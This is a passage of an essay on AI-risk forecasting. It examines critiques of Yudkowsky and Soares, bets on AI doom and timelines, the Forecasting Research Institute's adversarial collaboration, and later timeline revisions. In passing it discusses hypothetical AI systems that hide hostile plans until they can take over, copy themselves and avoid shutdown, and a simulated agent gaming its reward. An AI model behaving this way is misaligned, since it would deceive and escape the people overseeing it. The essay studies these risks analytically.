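A reader of the essay on another forum went further and called the alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. Someone else objected that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares' argument. If doom is just as likely with human drives as with alien ones, discovering that AIs have human drives should not reassure anyone, and pessimists have one fewer observation that could change their minds.

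Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". This creates a difficulty for them, because if the theory does predict such plotting, it is falsifiable and the evidence is against it. They answer that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever the evidence goes against them, but that is a complaint about two people more than about the theory.

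S.K. denied that the theory predicts visible plotting. No current model can take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. That suspicion is silly because we have long experience of coworkers and almost none are poisoners. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because nobody has similar experience of AI systems that could take over.

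One reader who commented on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' paper defended relying on logic because some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the setting as artificial. The complaint is fair, so critics should also say in advance which experiments they would accept.

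Another reader argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for foreseeing that AI would exploit flaws in its instructions, because researchers had observed this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

### The predictions Yudkowsky did make

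Some critics say that Yudkowsky makes no predictions, and others say that his predictions were wrong. The second group has plenty to cite. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written about gaps in the case for AI risk, collected examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022):

- In 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
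- In 2001, he guessed that his own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that rewrites itself, with little computing power. He suggested that world output might then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

Garfinkel's other three examples depend more on judgement. He thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite large gaps, had overrated arguments from expected utility theory, and had never publicly addressed the earlier misses. Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He concluded only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

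A defender replied that half the examples were more than fifteen years old, and that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Another reader answered that a failed forecast still counts even if the forecaster later disowns the opinion behind it. Others thought Garfinkel was punishing originality, since people who never make big claims have no failures to list.

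Garfinkel later wrote that he hadn't done enough to defend his conclusion about deference, that he should have explained how he picked the examples, and that he might drop the one about expected utility. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, because it so closely resembled what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

When asked in the 2021 debates whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence, Yudkowsky said "not especially that come to mind?" He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Companies now sell driverless rides in several American cities, so he was wrong, though he made the remark in passing and gave no probability.

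Yudkowsky had long argued that an AI would become powerful by improving itself, but deep learning advanced a long way through more computing power alone. He told Ngo that his argument wasn't false, because it concerned what a sufficiently capable AI would do, and something else had happened first. Ngo said the argument had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo concluded that people who had known in 2008 that a surprise was coming should have been less sure that self-improvement was the key to AI risk. Yudkowsky still thinks a smart enough AI that escapes control will improve itself, and he may be right. But Barnett and colleagues find it suspicious that he remained sure of catastrophe despite having been badly wrong about how AI would become powerful.

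### How much can argument alone support?

A claim that nobody can test may still be true. One researcher in the 2024 discussion considered the claim that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it well enough. Testing this would require a simulated world simple enough to study. But in a world that simple, the testers could list every way of killing the simulated people and penalise the AI for each one, so the AI would be safe there even if the claim holds in the real world. He concluded that the lack of a test should not change how likely we think the claim is.

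High confidence in catastrophe still has to be justified by observations or arguments. Someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, needs a combined likelihood ratio of 16 to reach 80% and about 400 to reach 99%. If optimists and pessimists expect the same observations, the whole ratio has to come from arguments. It is hard to justify such a large update with informal arguments. A conclusion that depends on five independent steps, each 90% likely to hold, is only 59% likely. MIRI's defenders answer that there are many separate routes to disaster, so the case doesn't depend on a single chain. More routes would raise the probability, but each of them also needs an argument.

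The case for caution requires much less confidence that catastrophe will happen. S.K. argued that even a 20% chance of genocide would be enough reason not to build superintelligence. Barnett himself puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 10 to 20%, but thinks longer lives and greater wealth are worth the risk. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and better predictions from MIRI wouldn't settle that.

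### Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Because a pessimist could not collect after the world ended, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by then, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

If money now and money later are worth the same, Yudkowsky breaks even when the chance of repaying is one half, i.e. when he gives doom by 2030 a 50% probability. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan. With a yearly interest rate r above inflation, and p for the probability of doom, the break-even condition is:

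100 = 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³

| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Yudkowsky expects to gain if his probability is above the break-even figure, and Caplan expects to gain if his is below it. At 5.5% interest, the bet is just a loan at a normal rate, and someone with higher-interest debts should take Caplan's money even if they think AI is harmless. So we can't infer much about Yudkowsky's probability from his acceptance unless we know what interest rate he had in mind.

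The upfront payment doesn't answer the credibility objection Yudkowsky raised with Patel, because Caplan would win the bet in 2030 even if the world ended soon afterwards.

In 2026, two readers of Barnett and colleagues tried to design a better version. One expected AI to have killed everyone or made money irrelevant by around 2035, and suggested taking $1,000 now and repaying $2,000 plus interest then. The other expected shares to grow 7.5% a year above inflation, which would turn $1,000 into about $1,920 over nine years, so they tied the repayment to the value of a global share fund. For a borrower who would otherwise invest in the same fund, the break-even probability is 50% again, however well shares do.

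The lender thought the chance of extinction this century was far below 1%, but saw a 25% chance that the borrower would default for reasons unrelated to AI. That default risk would have affected the price much more than any danger from AI. In the spring the borrower was still interested, but asked for another month or two to work out what probabilities to use.

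## When people name their conditions in advance, do their views move?

Several forecasters have said which events, before any catastrophe, would change their minds about AI risk, and some of those events have now happened. The forecaster may then change their probability, decide that the event meant less than they had expected, or find that it was never relevant to the real disagreement.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

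The most careful search for such events took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts. The other eleven, the concerned participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute recruited most of them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the institute picked both groups for their views, the study can't show how common either view is.

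The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave a probability of 0.1% and the median concerned participant gave 25%.

For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs by video. In the video meetings they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and selected four for about an hour's work each.

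For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the risk if the event didn't happen, because the two cases have to average out to the current forecast, as in Anna and Ben's experiment.

To illustrate a fairly informative crux, Rosenberg and colleagues imagined a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. If it didn't happen, that person would have to rise to 29.7%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might have a different crux, also with a 20% chance, that would raise their estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. At least half of each group had a question that was roughly this informative.

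The researchers also measured how far apart two people would expect to be once they knew the answer to a question. One of the best questions on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. But the typical pair was 22.7 percentage points apart and expected to be 21.48 points apart afterwards, so the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

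AI's economic effects, which Christiano later told Patel he would watch, were a weak crux. They might show when powerful AI will arrive, but both groups already expected it by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%.

By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, and one of the three went from 60% to 30%. That reaction was close to the good news Yudkowsky had described to Patel, but it came from outside the study.

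### What lay behind the rest of the gap?

One explanation is that 2030 is too early to learn much about the risk by 2100. Another is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%.

Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they are. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% closes less than 4% of the gap to 25%. But their odds have risen about tenfold, and reaching 25% would take a rise of about 333-fold, so measured in bits they have closed about 40% of the gap.

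The two groups could also interpret the same result differently before it occurred. When imagining an AI that resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a case that met the criteria only on a technicality.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had not misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The groups therefore disagreed about which outcome is the default, and no question that resolves by 2030 is likely to settle that.

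The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

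For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. People may have been deferring to their peers, but the researchers thought it more likely that they expected their peers to change their views only in response to surprising news.

The institute's researchers published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025). *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used an algorithm to map arguments from a popular podcast, also found that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. Evidence should therefore be able to settle them eventually.

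So far, AI experts have predicted the pace of AI progress better than superforecasters. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and also found that superforecasters were further off than AI experts. This is a reason to trust the experts more about pace, but both groups in the 2023 study expected powerful AI this century and still disagreed about what it would do.

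### Barnett's bet against short timelines

Barnett, who later criticised MIRI for making too few predictions, had already put his own view to the test. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post that gave a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones:

- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
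- a single training run using more than 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing hardware
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- a score above 80% on the hardest coding problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold medal at the Olympiad
- a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away at about human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

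They bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026, and one person staked $500 against their $500. For the start of 2030, they asked for odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500.

A commenter objected that the bet did not contradict the post, because someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance without having the 75% confidence in two milestones that the 2030 terms required. Barnett replied that the milestones were far easier to reach than dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.

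Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, though at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Because he expected to lose, a loss could be only weak evidence against his view. If he put the probability of two or more milestones being met above 50%, a loss would favour the view of someone who was certain of them by a likelihood ratio of less than 2. A win would have been stronger evidence for his view. If Barnett gave himself a 45% chance of winning and a believer in short timelines gave him 5%, the ratio would have been 9 in his favour.

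After Google announced a big improvement on the MATH benchmark, Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning the bet to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He moved his AGI forecast by only a few years, though, because he had downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He was probably right about the test, but he could have looked at the problems before betting. When someone offered to replace the test with a milestone closer to what he had intended, he declined.

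He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. He didn't think he had lost yet, but expected any win to rest on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid.

In his retrospective, Barnett found fault with nearly every milestone. Computing power for the largest training runs was already growing fast enough to meet the second one, and the 100,000 miles in the driving milestone is well below what most people drive in a lifetime. He was "quite shocked" that he had missed these problems. Only the dishwashing robot still seemed sound to him.

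By the time Barnett conceded the bet, his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, as current systems came to impress him more. It is unclear how much of this change came from the bet, since he wrote in the retrospective that he had already moved towards short timelines months before. A commenter thought he should accept that such AI was only a few years away, but Barnett refused because he expected regulation, war and other setbacks to delay the effects of impressive software. The bet tested benchmark scores, whereas his main disagreement with people who expected AGI soon was about how quickly high scores would change the world.

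### Greenblatt changes his mind twice

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set conditions that could be resolved much sooner. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he predicted that its time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 2 hours 45 minutes. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. He wrote that a result above six hours would mean progress had become unusually fast and would probably stay so, while a result below the recent trend would be strong evidence against such a speed-up in 2025 and 2026.

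GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, short of the trend's implied figure of about three hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, and he lowered his forecast for the full automation of AI research accordingly. A reader asked whether he was inferring too much from one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run.

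| When Greenblatt gave the forecast | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 25% |
| August 2025 | About 15% |
| Spring 2026 | A little under 30%, or perhaps 26% on a stricter definition |

He explained the reversal in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Several new models had performed better than he expected, and AI systems were completing software projects that would take a person months or years, provided they could easily check their own work. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and that a factor well above 100 was plausible.

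Greenblatt's conditions worked in the sense that he said what would change his view and then changed it. But METR's tasks were a poor guide to the work on which AI was advancing fastest, and within eight months his view was roughly what it had been at the start.

### Evidence that Patel had not named

In his 2025 essay on why AGI wasn't around the corner, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. He later pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that AI companies were training models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

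Patel changed his mind in November 2026, before either date had arrived. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was probably most of a decade away. He attributed the change to his debates with other people and to AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics. He also cited a new report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI progress had sped up.

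In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. But he had come to expect AI to automate AI research first, so AI might not pass his tests of office work until very late. Those tests were a reasonable way to judge when AI could replace an employee, but they gave little warning of AI research being automated first.

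Many others revised their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought most of them should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their own work. He also reported that Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted a pause. The conditions Christiano gave Patel in 2023 had no thresholds, so nobody can check whether he followed them.

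### Cruxes that are hard to test

METR's report did not persuade everyone that superintelligence was close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to argue for a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR had studied only how fast AI was taking over AI research. Many sceptics accept that this may happen soon, but think an AI that can do this research would still struggle to get the data it needs to master other fields. These sceptics would also have expected METR's finding, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

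Christiano had run into a similar difficulty in December 2022, when he compared views with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They managed to put numbers on one disagreement. Christiano expected 5 to 50% of investment in AI to go to alignment, depending on how serious the danger looked, and Alfour expected 1 to 5%. Even these forecasts would be hard to score, because companies rarely publish such figures and people disagree about which work counts as alignment.

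Alfour cared more about whether extra money and time would produce useful research. He doubted it, because researchers get so little feedback on whether their ideas would work on a much more capable system. If he is right about the feedback, his claim is also hard to test. Alignment budgets could grow tenfold and fund hundreds of papers, and the two men could still disagree about whether alignment was any closer to being solved.
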